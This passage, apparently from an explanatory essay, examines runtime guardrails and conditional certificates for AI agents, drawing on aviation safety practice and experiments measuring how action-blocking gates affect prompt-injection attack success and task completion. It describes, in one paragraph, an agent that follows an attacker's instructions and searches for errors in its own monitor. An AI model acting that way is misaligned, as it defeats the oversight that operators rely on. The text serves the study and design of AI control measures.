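The payment cap fits this model well because the state is a number, the limit is exact, and refusing a payment is usually safe. The model is a poor fit for the email policy, because nobody can measure how close an email is to being a violation. The email monitor is also itself a language model, and nobody can produce the evidence that DO-178C requires for one.

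Recovery also differs, because an agent whose monitor blocks an action remains in charge and proposes another, whereas the complex controller in Simplex no longer operates the machine after a switch. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes with and without a gate. A strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate reduced successful attacks only to 30.

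Ray then compared 389 episodes pair by pair. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks, but another five succeeded only when the gate was on. The lenient gate prevented 29, but another 22 succeeded only when it was on. Ray concludes that blocking changed what the agent did next. A design closer to Simplex would end the session after a serious violation, or hand the task to a simple program with fixed steps. Ending the session does little harm if the task is a payment, but it could leave a database half changed.

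Aviation's evidence about failure rates also transfers poorly to AI agents. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions may search for errors in its monitor, which a drone's flight software doesn't do with its altimeter. An operator can adopt aviation's structure, its strict demands on the monitor and its rule against single failures, but still needs separate evidence about attacks.

### Do conditional certificates help or mislead?

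Koomullil argues that a certificate's dependence on unproven conditions is not a defect, because any system that processes natural language depends on judgements that nobody can prove. The benefit of the certificate is that its conditions are "named, machine-auditable, and rejectable", whereas a confidence score hides them.

One of Koomullil's experiments supports this. Search systems represent each text as a list of numbers, and one of the certificates concerns how far that representation moves when somebody edits the text. The certificate is useful only if changes of meaning move the representation further than harmless rewording does. This condition held for 20% to 30% of short queries written to be difficult and for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs, although the proof was correct in both cases. An operator who knows the condition can accept the certificate for long paragraphs and reject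 it for short queries, which a single confidence score would not allow.

The objection to such certificates is that people remember the word "guarantee" and forget the conditions, including the weakest one, which largely determines the total risk. Dobrin and Chmiel's paper shows how this can happen even when researchers are careful. The abstract reports a machine-checked proof and 6,240 attempts without a bypass. The untested assumption about the signing key appears only in the body, as does the fact that the proof about the running code covers a function with twelve possible inputs. The omission is avoidable, since Ray's abstract includes a warning that a calibrated threshold may block everything.

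Listing the conditions doesn't ensure that anybody acts on them. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had left many hazards open or unclassified. The official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for decades.

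A list also contains only the conditions that somebody thought of. Before the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore flaw became known, for example, an author might not have thought to list the assumption that an agent's tools can't run without its model.

Koomullil's argument is therefore convincing for the listed conditions, as long as someone has the authority to reject the certificate when one fails. The objection is mostly about presentation, and an operator can largely answer it by stating the weakest condition in the same sentence as the guarantee.

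### Ray's reporting standard

Ray's reporting standard for guardrails, outlined earlier, puts much of this into practice. Under it, developers should publish a guardrail's policy, trusted inputs and error rates, along with the basis of any certificate. They should also provide paired runs, like the 389 above, that could show whether blocking changes the agent's behaviour.

The requirement about rates replaces AUC, a common summary figure that gives the probability that a judge scores a random violation higher than a random legitimate action. Two judges can have the same AUC and perform very differently at the operator's threshold. Ray instead recommends a concrete target, such as missing at most 5% of violations while blocking at most 10% of legitimate actions.

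The standard makes it harder to present a weak result as a strong one. Anyone presenting a gate that blocks 78% of calls, as Ray's strict gate did, would have to report that figure next to the gate's low attack rate. But apart from the trusted metadata, the standard doesn't cover whether the monitor's record is complete or its code is intact. An operator should therefore add the assumption table, with an estimate of *q* for each row or a statement that none exists.

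For the payments assistant, the resulting statement could be short:

> The assistant pays no recipient more than $1,000 a day, provided no copy of the bank login exists outside the gateway and six other listed assumptions hold. A search in September found no copy, but we have no estimate of the chance that it missed one. If a copy exists, the bank's own limit keeps losses to $5,000 a day, and the nightly comparison with the bank's statement should reveal any use of the copy within a day.
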